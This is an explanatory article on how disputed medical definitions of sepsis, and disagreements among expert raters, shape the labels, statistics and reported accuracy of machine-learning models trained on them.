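# Training AI toward a target that experts define inconsistently

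## What does it mean for a training target to have no settled ground truth?

Machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples. The label serves as the ground truth, the answer that counts as correct when developers train a model and when they score it afterwards. Often the label is undisputed, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle. But developers also train models on labels that specialists define in different ways, such as whether a patient has sepsis or whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. A disputed target is a training target whose definition or application competent experts disagree about. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the best-documented example. Several official definitions of it are in force at the same time, and hospitals run automatic alerts based on different ones.

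*Sepsis Definitions* (Kalantari, Mallemat and Weingart, 2017) describes a 55-year-old man who arrives at an emergency department after two days of severe abdominal pain. He has a urinary tract infection, a fever, a heart rate of 110 and a very high white-cell count, but his blood pressure is not low. His blood lactate, a rough sign of tissue stress, is 4 millimoles per litre. Under SEP-1, the measure US Medicare uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care, an infected patient with a first lactate that high is in septic shock, the most severe category. Under the international definition in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), he does not have sepsis at all.

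(Kalantari and colleagues reach the Sepsis-3 verdict by way of a quick bedside screen, which is not the actual rule. The actual rule is suspected infection plus a rise of two or more points in SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. The verdict survives the correction: SOFA has no item for lactate, and none of the values in the case report earns the man a point.)

American hospitals can encounter both rules. *Hospital Sepsis Program Core Elements*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defines sepsis in the Sepsis-3 wording and also lists SEP-1 among the reporting requirements that hospitals may have to meet. For the man, the difference is partly a matter of paperwork. SEP-1 requires just over four litres of fluid for someone of his weight, but Kalantari and colleagues note that most clinicians would give him antibiotics, fluids and a bed whichever definition they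 used. His doctors can treat him without deciding whether he has sepsis, but someone building a sepsis alert has to label his vital signs and laboratory values 1 or 0, and that choice changes what the model learns from the same record. No further test would decide the label, since sepsis, as Singer and colleagues acknowledge, has no gold standard diagnostic test.

### Constructs and the labels that stand in for them

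Sepsis is a construct: an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that people have to infer from things they can observe. *Evolution of the Concept of Sepsis* lists it among medical constructs beside coma and dementia. The term comes from the social sciences, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought it to bear on computer systems. Their plainest contrast is between height, which a ruler measures, and socioeconomic status, which a researcher must piece together from income, wealth, education and occupation. (Even height takes some deciding. Do shoes count? What about someone who uses a wheelchair?)

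An operational definition turns a construct into something one can compute or record, as "suspected infection plus two SOFA points" does for sepsis. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers train on in place of the construct they care about, usually because it is already in a database. Jacobs and Wallach's main example concerns US programmes that offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses. Developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest care needs, but trained models to predict care costs. Patients who have trouble getting care have lower costs for the same needs, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. AI safety testing makes similar substitutions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds measures such as refusal rates used in place of real-world harm,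 although halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm.

A label can let its users down in two separate ways. It may lack reliability, which is how far repeated or independent measurements of the same case agree. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the textbook formula. An observed score $X$ is a true score $T$ plus an error $E$, and reliability is the share of the variance in $X$ that comes from $T$:

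$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

A training target may also lack construct validity, which is how far a measurement captures the construct it is used to measure. A program that computes a SOFA score twice from the same record gets the same number both times. This perfect reliability doesn't establish whether the score tracks a "dysregulated host response", the core of the Sepsis-3 definition. The Sepsis-3 task force acknowledges that no current clinical measure reflects that response.

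When there is no true answer to compare against, researchers have to argue for validity from indirect evidence. Jacobs and Wallach set out seven kinds and treat validity as a matter of degree. Four matter most for disputed targets: whether the measure covers the relevant aspects of the construct (content validity), whether it agrees with other accepted measures (convergent), whether it predicts related outcomes that are not part of the measure (predictive), and what happens when people act on it (consequential). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same vocabulary to language models that grade other models' answers. The Sepsis-3 task force relied on predictive validity, using the records of 148,907 patients with suspected infection to check how well each candidate score predicted death in hospital or a long stay in intensive care. This evidence is reasonable but limited, since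 age also predicts death in hospital and is not a test for sepsis.

### Four steps from a concept to a label

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from the political scientists Adcock and Collier that shows where in this process people can disagree. It starts with the background concept, the whole loose range of meanings a word has. People narrow that range into a systematized concept, an explicit definition that also links the idea to things people can observe. From the definition they build a measurement instrument, such as a scoring rule, annotator guidelines or a trained classifier. Then they apply the instrument to actual cases to get measurements.

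For sepsis, the background concept is roughly "an infection that has become dangerous to the whole body". The Sepsis-3 definition, which refers to life-threatening organ dysfunction, is a systematized concept. The instrument is SOFA with its two-point cut-off, plus a rule for what counts as suspected infection. The measurement is the 1 or 0 beside the 55-year-old man, and it is the only one of the four that a model receives.

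Wallach and colleagues call arguments about the definition conceptual and arguments about the instrument operational. *Comparative Analyses of the Impact of Different Criteria for Sepsis Diagnosis* contains an example of each. The study covered intensive-care patients with a brain haemorrhage, 129 of whom developed an infection. Under the oldest definition, which asks for signs of inflammation, 125 of the 129 had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, which asks for organ failure, 60 did. That gap is mostly conceptual, because the two definitions differ on what makes an infection sepsis. The researchers then computed Sepsis-3 in two ways that differed only in how they scored the cardiovascular part of SOFA. Each way produced exactly 60 cases, but only 49 patients were on both lists. This disagreement is operational, since both methods used the same definition, and comparing only the totals would have missed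 it.

Measurements can also diverge when definition and instrument are fixed, because a laboratory value is missing or someone copies it wrongly.

One reason to keep the steps separate is to let more people take part. If the construct is text that demeans a social group, members of that group may have much to contribute to the definition. (One suggestion that Wallach and colleagues mention is to include calling disabled people "inspirational".) Few of them will be able to find the same choice in a classifier's code. Machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves annotators to supply their own definitions. On two well-known benchmarks for stereotypes, crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445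 language-model benchmarks in which more than half rested on a contested definition or on none.

### Why competent people label the same case differently

Some disagreements are slips, as when a nurse reads the creatinine from yesterday's column or an annotator clicks the wrong button. Either would correct the mistake if given the case again.

Other disagreements come from missing information. After major surgery, organ failure may be due to sepsis or to the inflammation that surgery itself causes, and the chart may not show which. In *High vasopressor doses are associated with decreased tissue oxygenation*, two anaesthetists judged each patient independently, and the head of their department settled the cases on which they differed. The team added an "unsure" label for ambiguous cases. A clearer laboratory result might have led the two anaesthetists to agree. Without one, the ground truth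 for a disputed patient is the department head's opinion, and the finished labels don't show which patients were disputed.

People with the same facts and the same idea of the disease can also set different thresholds for diagnosing it. Under SEP-1, a lactate above 2 counts as a sign of organ dysfunction. Kalantari and colleagues object that earlier trials used 4 and that Medicare cites no source for the lower figure. Similarly, some graders of essays or chatbot replies are stricter than others.

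Experts also define a target differently when they need it for different purposes. A doctor at the bedside wants early warning and will accept some false alarms, while an agency counting cases across a country needs a rule that works on any hospital's records. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event is a surveillance definition of this second kind, with simplified criteria for organ dysfunction. *External validity of Adult Sepsis Event's simplified eSOFA criteria* compared those criteria with Sepsis-3 in 1,716 infected patients in Beijing. Of these, 935 met Sepsis-3, 573 met the simplified criteria and 475 met both. Much of that gap could remain even if every record were complete and every calculation correct. Branford and Kraft give an example from AI testing. A software engineer and a cognitive scientist may both want to measure a model's "mathematical ability", but the engineer wants to know whether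 an application will give right answers, and the scientist wants to compare the model with human thinking.

Finally, people disagree because they hold different values. US courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, with new arrests serving as a proxy for reoffending. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company that makes it replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Several researchers then proved that when the groups' reoffending rates differ, a score like this cannot equalise both the error rates and the probability of reoffending given a high score. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the dispute seemed to be about formulas but was really about what fairness is. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, go further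 and assume value pluralism, the view that people with different values can reach opposite conclusions and each have a valid position. But even if only one side is right about fairness, no extra fact about a defendant will show which.

Actual disputes mix technical questions with questions of value. Where to set a lactate threshold, for example, depends partly on how many patients one is willing to overtreat to catch one more who needs help, which is a value judgment.

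### What more raters can fix

The standard remedy for noisy labels is to ask more people and average. Jacobs and Wallach explain why it works for a ruler. If $h$ is a person's height and measurement $n$ is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n,$$

then the average of many measurements converges on $h$, provided that the errors $\epsilon_n$ have no overall lean in one direction. Slips mostly meet that condition, so extra raters wash them out. Other errors don't. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men by more, and collecting more self-reports only makes the wrong answer more precise. Missing information often behaves like this too. If no rater has seen the laboratory result, they may all lean the same way.

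When experts disagree because they have different purposes or values, there is no single $h$ for their errors to scatter around. Suppose 60% of a pool of raters apply SEP-1 and 40% apply Sepsis-3. The average label for the man with the lactate of 4 will settle at 0.6, and adding ten thousand more raters will only make that figure more precise. The 0.6 is the share of raters who use SEP-1, not the probability that he has sepsis. A developer could lower it to 0.2 by recruiting more Sepsis-3 users, without anyone learning anything new about the patient. Sometimes the developer wants such an average. If the target is "what most doctors in this hospital would call it", surveying those doctors is the right way to measure it, though the survey doesn't establish which rule to use.

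Reducible disagreement is disagreement that would shrink if raters had more information or clearer instructions. Disagreements caused by slips or missing information are usually reducible. Instructions can also make raters agree on a threshold or a purpose, but then whoever wrote the instructions has made the choice for them. If a hospital tells a hundred chart reviewers to apply SEP-1, they will agree about the 55-year-old man, but supporters of Sepsis-3 will think they are all wrong.

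### Reading the statistics

Made-up counts can show how the usual statistics behave when a target is disputed. Suppose an alert runs on 1,000 patients and two rules, A and B, define sepsis differently.

| | Septic under both rules | Only under A | Only under B | Under neither | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fires | 30 | 20 | 5 | 45 | 100 |
| Alert silent | 30 | 40 | 15 | 815 | 900 |
| All | 60 | 60 | 20 | 860 | 1,000 |

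Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true cases under the chosen definition. The same 100 alerts include 50 true cases under definition A and 35 under definition B, so the PPV is 50% or 35% depending on the definition.

AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. For an alert that only fires or stays silent, it equals the average of the share of cases caught and the share of non-cases left alone. The alert catches 50 of 120 cases and leaves alone 830 of 880 non-cases under A, compared with 35 of 80 and 855 of 920 under B, which gives an AUROC of 0.68 under both. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote one AUROC for both definitions, while the nurses who answer the alerts would find half of them justified under A and about a third under B.

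Kappa measures agreement between two raters, or two rules, after subtracting what chance would produce. A and B give the same answer for 920 of the 1,000 patients. That sounds high, but most patients are septic under neither rule, and two rules that handed out their labels at random, at the same rates, would still agree about 82% of the time. So kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.920 - 0.819}{1 - 0.819} \approx 0.56,$$

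where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 what chance gives. The two ways of scoring SOFA in the brain-haemorrhage patients had a kappa of 0.66. For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is close kin to the reliability formula above: the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases. Some versions count a rater who is always one point stricter as a source of disagreement and others ignore it, so two ICCs are not always comparable. And a low kappa or ICC is silent about causes. Careless raters and raters with opposed values can produce the same figure.

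Developers of language models rely directly on people's judgments of qualities such as helpfulness, because they have no equivalent of a hospital record. In preference learning, they show people two replies to the same prompt and ask them to choose the better one or rate each. They train a reward model to predict those judgments, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The recorded choices are a proxy label for helpfulness or harmlessness, much as costs were for care needs. The reward model usually gives each reply a single score that doesn't depend on who the rater was. The data record a tired annotator's mistake and a physician's considered objection in the same form, as a preference for one reply over the other.

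## Why do doctors and health agencies define sepsis differently?

To diagnose sepsis, a doctor must judge whether the patient has an infection, whether an organ has recently begun to fail, and whether the infection is the reason (Rhee, Kadri and colleagues, 2016, *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*). Laboratory tests help, but they often leave at least one of these questions open. Laboratories confirm an infection by growing a microbe from blood, urine or another fluid. That can take two days or more, and Singer and colleagues note that only 30% to 40% of sepsis cases have a positive culture. Organ failure is easier to detect, but its cause may be unclear. A weak heart can also produce shock, and severe injury or an inflamed pancreas can set off much the same bodily response as an infection.

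Researchers also don't know of a single mechanism that a test could look for. They once thought of sepsis as too much inflammation, but they now think that the body also suppresses inflammation early on, and that its hormones, metabolism and blood clotting change. Newer tests have not solved this problem. In 2026 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes international treatment guidelines, made no recommendation on the current rapid diagnostics because its 69-member panel found too little evidence, according to CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship*.

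Without a test, professional societies and government agencies have written rules. Five of them matter here.

| Definition | Issued by | Rule in brief | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-1 (1991) | Two US medical societies | Infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation | Screening and choosing trial patients |
| Sepsis-2 (2001) | Five US and European societies | The same idea with a longer list of signs | Bedside diagnosis |
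| SEP-1 (2015) | US Medicare | Infection, two signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction | Judging hospitals' care |
| Sepsis-3 (2016) | Two intensive-care societies, one US and one European | Suspected infection plus a rise of two or more SOFA points | Research and prognosis |
| Adult Sepsis Event | US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Treatment for presumed infection plus organ dysfunction, both read from electronic records | Counting cases |

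### From inflammation to organ failure

The 1991 conference defined sepsis as an infection plus systemic inflammatory response syndrome, or SIRS. A patient has SIRS if they have at least two of four signs: a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a heart rate above 90, fast breathing, and an abnormally high or low white-cell count. Sepsis with organ dysfunction was called "severe sepsis", and sepsis with low blood pressure that fluids did not correct was called septic shock. According to *Immune Mechanisms Underlying Susceptibility to Endotoxin Shock in Aged Hosts*, doctors valued the criteria as a simple screen that helped them start treatment promptly and decide who could enter a clinical trial.

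The rule is easy to apply, but it counts a great many people as having sepsis. Someone with influenza, a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 95 meets it. Singer and colleagues point out that many hospital patients have SIRS without ever developing an infection. The rule also misses some very sick people. In Australia and New Zealand, one in eight patients who entered intensive care with an infection and new organ failure had fewer than two SIRS signs.

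A second conference revisited the definitions in 2001, partly out of concern that clinicians did not fully understand them, according to *Biomarkers for Point-of-Care Diagnosis of Sepsis*. The conference lengthened the list of signs but proposed no alternative definitions because it lacked evidence for them. The longer list was no more sensitive or specific than the old one and never replaced it, according to *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*. *The Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, a paper on research priorities, objects that both definitions rest on expert opinion. For example, it calls the limit they both set for low blood pressure, 90 millimetres of mercury, arbitrary.

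Sepsis-3, written by 19 specialists, tried to improve on earlier definitions by separating what sepsis is from the criteria for recognising it in a patient. It made organ dysfunction part of the definition and dropped "severe sepsis" as redundant. Under the new definition, much of what doctors had called severe sepsis counts as sepsis, and much of what they had called sepsis counts only as an infection.

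The task force's evidence for the new criteria was stronger in intensive care than outside it. Among intensive-care patients with suspected infection, SOFA predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.64 for SIRS. Outside intensive care the figures were 0.79 and 0.76, a much smaller advantage. The task force wanted consistent research and earlier recognition of sepsis, but it did not intend SOFA as a guide to treatment, and it warned doctors not to delay treating an infection because a patient scores below two points. Critics argue that a definition based on organ failure draws attention away from the earlier stage, when sepsis is easiest to treat. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2017 guidelines adopted the new wording but did not recommend the quick bedside screen that came with it, as Kalantari and colleagues report.

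### Rules for judging hospitals and counting cases

Medicare, by contrast, wanted to know whether hospitals gave septic patients the right care on time, so it needed a rule for deciding which patients to check. Its SEP-1 measure keeps the older category of severe sepsis. Hospitals find candidates through the diagnosis codes in patients' records, and reviewers then read the charts.

Rhee and colleagues object that the codes depend on what each doctor calls sepsis, which varies widely. Incentives can also change the codes. When US hospitals faced possible penalties for pneumonia in ventilated patients, reported cases fell, partly because staff applied subjective criteria more strictly. Payment can have the opposite effect. Singer and colleagues list coding for higher reimbursement among the reasons some countries report more sepsis. Both kinds of incentive can change the reported rate without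 any change in patients' health.

The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event relies on treatments and test results instead of diagnosis codes. Rhee and colleagues describe the underlying approach, in which a computer searches a patient's record for signs that doctors treated an infection, such as a blood culture and antibiotics. It also searches for signs of organ dysfunction at about the same time, such as the use of a ventilator, drugs that raise blood pressure, or a set change in a laboratory value. Two hospitals that apply the rule to the same record should get the same result, which makes it suitable for following trends. But Rhee and colleagues concede that the rule cannot establish whether the patient was really infected, or whether the infection caused the organ dysfunction.

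### Ninety-four specialists and five patients

Doctors also disagree when they are trying to apply the same definition. In late 2015, shortly before Sepsis-3 came out, Rhee and colleagues sent five written cases to about 575 physicians, most of them intensive-care specialists. The physicians were asked to classify each case as SIRS, sepsis, severe sepsis, septic shock or none of these. Each description covered the patient's whole hospital stay, so the physicians didn't have to rely on the first hour's results.

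Ninety-four physicians completed the survey, a response rate of 16.8%. Their overall agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.29. One of the five cases, E, was a control that described a patient with bacteria in the blood who went into shock and died of multiple organ failure. Ninety of the 94 physicians called it septic shock. Without that case, kappa fell to 0.11, not far above chance. Merging categories didn't improve agreement. Kappa was 0.23 for severe sepsis or septic shock against all other answers, and 0.18 for any kind of sepsis against none.

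Case A divided the physicians most visibly. The patient had a history of heart failure and suspected pneumonia, and developed shock and respiratory failure.

| Diagnosis for case A | Share of physicians |
|---|---|
| Septic shock | 34.0% |
| Severe sepsis | 14.9% |
| Sepsis | 5.3% |
| SIRS | 16.0% |
| None of these | 29.8% |

The two most popular answers were the most serious diagnosis on the list and no diagnosis from the list at all.

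Poor knowledge of the definitions does not seem to explain the physicians' disagreement. The 45 physicians who were strongly confident they could apply the definitions had a kappa of 0.28, no better than the whole group's. Of 172 explanations that physicians gave for withholding a diagnosis of severe sepsis or septic shock, only one showed a misunderstanding of the definition. In 49%, the physician accepted the infection but thought organ dysfunction was absent or too mild. In 22%, the physician saw both infection and organ dysfunction but did not think one had caused the other. In 19%, the physician saw organ dysfunction without infection, and in 10%, the physician saw neither.

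The exact kappa is uncertain because the response rate was low, and because 90% of the physicians worked in academic hospitals and two-thirds in the northeastern United States. Rhee and colleagues suspect that people who answer a survey about sepsis know more about it than those who don't, in which case true agreement could be even lower. The choice of cases matters more, because four of the five were ambiguous and a random sample of patients with suspected infection would probably include more easy ones. Still, the physicians rated the cases very or extremely realistic 74% of the time.

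Other research teams have reached kappas of 0.6 to 0.8 when reviewing charts for severe sepsis. Their reviewers trained on shared cases, filled in standard forms and met to resolve disagreements. Ordinary doctors do none of this before they write "sepsis" in a record. The training may have taught the reviewers something they didn't know, or it may only have taught them to use the same cutoff.

### Real patients in seven hospitals

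A study of 249 intensive-care patients in seven US hospitals shows how much the timing of the judgment matters. Every patient had at least two SIRS signs, and doctors had to decide whether the cause was an infection (sepsis), something else (SIRS) or unclear. The attending physician and a specialist investigator who was not treating the patient each gave a first opinion within a day of admission. After discharge, two investigators reviewed the record, with a third to settle differences, and then three outside experts gave their verdict.

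| Opinions compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Attending physician and investigator, both on the first day | 0.68 |
| Attending physician on the first day and investigators after discharge | 0.62 |
| Attending physician on the first day and outside experts | 0.58 |
| Investigators after discharge and outside experts | 0.79 |

These kappas set chance agreement at one in three because there were three possible answers. They are not directly comparable with those of Rhee and colleagues, whose physicians had five options and mostly hard cases. Within the study, the pattern suggests that later information changed some minds. But the 0.79 probably overstates the experts' agreement, because they saw the investigators' conclusions before giving their own.

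More information helped least when the suspected infection was in the lungs. Kappa between first and later opinions averaged 0.24 for respiratory infections and 0.70 for infections elsewhere. Even when both sides had the evidence from the full stay, kappa reached only 0.50 for respiratory cases. Pneumonia is hard to tell from other lung problems, and a chest X-ray is often inconclusive. When the researchers required the investigators' verdict and all three experts to agree, 69 patients had sepsis, 106 did not, and 74 (almost 30%) had no agreed diagnosis.

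The treating doctors gave antibiotics before they were certain of an infection, including to 60 of the 106 patients who were later unanimously judged to have had none. Treating these patients may have been sensible, but it complicates any definition of sepsis that counts antibiotics as evidence of infection.

### A new score inside an old definition

The organ-failure score, SOFA, changed in October 2025. It dated from 1996, and intensive care had since adopted new drugs and machines that the score did not cover. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a panel of 60 experts proposed revisions and tested them on 3.34 million intensive-care admissions in nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems and the range of 0 to 24 points but changes many thresholds. In one large US database, 49%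 of patients had the same total score under SOFA-2, 40% scored lower and 11% scored higher.

SOFA-2 grades organ dysfunction in any critically ill adult, including a car crash victim with no infection, so it is not a new definition of sepsis. Sepsis-3 also requires a suspected infection. The Sepsis-3 task force had asked for an updated SOFA in future versions, but the SOFA-2 group did not decide whether a two-point rise should remain the cut-off for sepsis now that the points mean something different.

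Two invented patients show why that matters. Both have an infection and were healthy before it. The first has a moderately low blood-oxygen ratio of 250 and is otherwise normal. That ratio earns two points under the old score and one under the new score, SOFA-2, so the patient has sepsis only under the old score. The second weighs 120 kilograms and has passed 50 millilitres of urine an hour for more than twelve hours. The old score gives no points for this because its limit is 500 millilitres a day, whatever the patient's size. SOFA-2 adjusts for body weight and gives two points, so this patient has sepsis only under SOFA-2.

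*Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the Sepsis-3 rule to 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection in the United States and the Netherlands, once with the old SOFA score and once with SOFA-2. Both versions gave the same result for 89.6% of patients, which works out to a kappa of about 0.79. Another 6.8% met the rule only with SOFA-2, and 3.5% only with the old score. Most of the differences came from the lung and kidney items.

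Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2026) also found more sepsis with the new score, SOFA-2, than with the old one (49.0% of patients against 45.5%). Kappas for agreement between the two scores were 0.89 to 0.91. Their main data came from 11,669 admissions to three Chinese hospitals. But *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, also from 2026, found fewer cases with SOFA-2: 249, compared with 269 for the old score and 319 for SIRS. All 249 were among the 269. Whether SOFA-2 finds more or fewer cases may therefore depend on the hospital. It could find more in a unit with many heavy patients, or many on high-flow oxygen, and fewer in other units.

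Death rates don't show which version is right. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 15.6% of patients with sepsis under both versions died in intensive care, compared with 6.7% of those without sepsis under either. Death rates fell in between for patients with sepsis under only one version, at 9.2% for SOFA-2 and 8.3% for the old score. Both of these groups were at some extra risk, so excluding either would leave out patients a doctor might want to watch.

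Advice to hospitals already differs. Zhu and colleagues recommend using both scores until experts agree on updated sepsis criteria. Zhao and colleagues suggest the two-point threshold may not need to change. In *Reviewing SOFA-2*, written for staff who check hospitals' diagnostic records, Prescott tells organisations that use Sepsis-3 to review the new score and apply it to their existing practices. Two hospitals that both say they use Sepsis-3 can now count different patients as having sepsis.

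### Facts about the patient and purposes of the definition

The disagreement over case A would largely end if doctors had a perfect test for infection and another that showed whether an infection had caused an organ to fail. Of the 39 physicians who explained why they had not diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock in that case, 23 thought the patient had no infection and 16 thought the infection had not caused the organ failure. These disagreements are about facts and are therefore reducible, like most of those over pneumonia in the seven hospitals.

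The tests would do little to settle case B, a woman with a kidney infection whose kidneys briefly worked less well. Thirty-six of the 38 explanations accepted that she had an infection but said her organ dysfunction was missing or too mild. One physician did not count the kidney trouble because it had "resolved with fluids and antibiotics." Another physician could know every laboratory value in her chart and still count it. Across all the cases, 70 of the 172 explanations were about whether an infection was present or had caused the organ dysfunction, and 84 were about whether the dysfunction was present or bad enough. Some of those 84 may have been misreadings of the chart, so the share of disagreements that perfect tests would not resolve is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be small.

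How sick a patient must be to count as having sepsis depends on what the diagnosis is for, so researchers, doctors and agencies could each be right to reject the others' definitions for their own work. A researcher testing a drug can't accept as many false positives as a bedside doctor will, because patients without sepsis would dilute any effect. Medicare needs a rule that hospitals can't easily manipulate and that identifies patients who should have received the required care. The CDC can tolerate a rule that misses a fifth of cases, as long as that share stays about the same everywhere and every year.

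A better understanding of the disease could narrow these differences. If a blood test could measure the harmful response directly, researchers and doctors might well base a shared definition on it. They would still have to choose a cut-off, and the CDC would still need something that every hospital already records.

The review *Is "pre-sepsis" the new sepsis?* questions whether Sepsis-3 suits both bedside care and basic science. A poor fit may do little harm at the bedside, because the 2026 guidelines let doctors give antibiotics immediately when sepsis is definite and take time for more tests when there is a reasonable chance that it is something else. A training label of 1 or 0 can't record that difference in certainty.

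## What does a model learn when its label is one definition among several?

Hospital records have no entry for the moment a patient became septic. Developers who want to train an alert therefore write a program that applies one of the definitions to old records and labels each patient, and often each hour of each stay, as septic or not. The model learns to predict that program's output. How well the output matches what a doctor would call sepsis depends on the definition and on smaller choices it leaves open.

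Most research teams take their labels from a published rule. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) cites a review of 22 sepsis-prediction studies, all but one of which labelled patients with a rule such as Sepsis-3.

### How a program computes the label

The program can't directly observe a doctor's suspicion of infection, so it infers it from a blood culture and a course of antibiotics close together in time. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, describe the usual rule. Antibiotics must follow the culture within 72 hours, or the culture must follow the antibiotics within 24 hours. The earlier of the two events counts as the time of suspicion. Cohen and colleagues also required at least two doses of antibiotics within 96 hours,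 which excludes single preventive doses.

The program then computes the SOFA score throughout the stay and looks for the first time it is two points above its initial value. In Cohen and colleagues' main version, this rise had to occur between 24 hours before the suspicion and 12 hours after it. A patient who meets both conditions is labeled 1.

Other teams add conditions and still call the result Sepsis-3. *Applying artificial neural network for early detection of sepsis* requires 72 consecutive hours of intravenous antibiotics, and *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* requires at least four days. A patient whose doctors stop the antibiotics after two days can be labeled septic in Cohen and colleagues' data but not in the other two studies.

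### Predicting what doctors will do

Doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so half of the label records what doctors do. If two patients are equally ill but only one has a doctor who thinks of infection, only that patient can be labelled 1. The other goes into the training data as an example of someone without sepsis. A model trained this way may learn not to raise alerts for the kind of patient doctors overlook, for whom an alert would be most useful.

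In intensive care, the Sepsis-3 label can depend almost entirely on whether infection is suspected. Hagmann and colleagues studied 620 patients from a surgical intensive-care unit in Mannheim, Germany. The SOFA score was below two in only 522 of the 28,122 observations with a suspected or confirmed infection, so nearly all of these observations also met the organ-failure condition. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model that adds up a separate curve for each input, which shows what each one contributes. With suspected infection as an input, the SOFA score added nothing, and the model reproduced the Sepsis-3 labels with a fit of 98%, where 100% would be perfect, compared with 6% when suspected infection was left out.

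### When the answer is among the inputs

That experiment also shows a second problem, circularity, because one of the model's inputs was a fact that the researchers had used to compute the label. Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, explain circularity with a seesaw. Suppose someone tests the law of the lever by checking whether people on a balanced seesaw have the weights that the law predicts. If the people can be weighed only on a beam balance, which relies on the same law, the test assumes what it is supposed to check. A spring scale would avoid this problem because it doesn't rely on that law.

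Hagmann and colleagues' clearest demonstration uses the liver part of SOFA, which depends on a single blood value, bilirubin. They gave their model bilirubin and four other measurements. It reproduced the liver score perfectly, its curve for bilirubin had steps at the official thresholds, and the other four measurements contributed nothing. When they removed bilirubin, the fit fell to 26%.

They then trained a neural network on all 43 available measurements, and it reached 97% accuracy. When they hid bilirubin from the trained network, it predicted a liver score of 0 in 99.7% of cases, and accuracy fell to 76%, about the same as always answering 0. This matters because hospital patients may go days without a bilirubin test. But a network trained without bilirubin from the start also reached only 76%, so the other measurements may carry little information about this score.

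The circularity is greatest when the inputs and the label come from the same moment. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues trained their models only on data from before the onset of sepsis. Forecasting this evening's creatinine from this morning's is a genuine prediction, and a doctor might find it useful. But success would show only that the model can tell who is about to cross the rule's thresholds, not that the thresholds mark the disease.

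Published studies often leave the timing unclear. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* (González Garcés, Valencia García and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of intensive-care models. Several used severity scores such as SOFA as labels, as predictors or to choose patients. In some, the inputs included signs of organ failure so close to the labelled onset that the model may have been detecting sepsis that had already begun.

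### When did the sepsis begin?

An early-warning model also needs an onset time, which Sepsis-3 does not specify. Different researchers have used the time the SOFA score rose, the time infection was suspected, or whichever came first.

Suppose a patient's SOFA score rises by two points at hour 10. A doctor takes blood cultures at hour 16 and starts antibiotics an hour later. An alert at hour 12 is two hours late if sepsis began with the SOFA rise, but four hours early if it began when infection was suspected, which the blood cultures date to hour 16. The earlier-event rule also puts onset at hour 10.

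The choice of onset also changes the labels the model trains on. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* describes a widely used public dataset from a 2019 competition in which a septic patient's hours count as positive from six hours before onset. Under that rule, the same vital signs at hour 5 of the example are labeled positive if onset is the SOFA rise and negative if onset is the suspicion of infection.

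Cohen and colleagues measured how much the choice of definition matters. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, so their results demonstrate the effect on older data but don't show how well current alerts perform. They found between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis, depending on how they defined its onset. For each definition, they trained three types of model (boosted decision trees, a neural network and a survival model) to estimate every hour the risk of sepsis six hours ahead.

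The table gives the AUROC of each. The figures in brackets come from a later check in which the researchers excluded the same patients whichever onset time they used.

| Onset time | Decision trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA rise | 0.832 (0.832) | 0.805 (0.796) | 0.799 (0.785) |
| Suspicion of infection | 0.869 (0.851) | 0.856 (0.805) | 0.844 (0.795) |
| Earlier of the two | 0.829 (0.829) | 0.793 (0.793) | 0.780 (0.780) |

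Changing the onset time moved AUROC by 0 to 0.06, and changing the type of model moved it by 0.01 to 0.05. The decision trees, the best model, scored 0.829 on the hardest onset time, while the survival model, the worst, scored 0.844 on the easiest. Someone who saw these scores in separate papers could easily conclude that the survival model was better, although the decision trees beat it whenever both had the same label.

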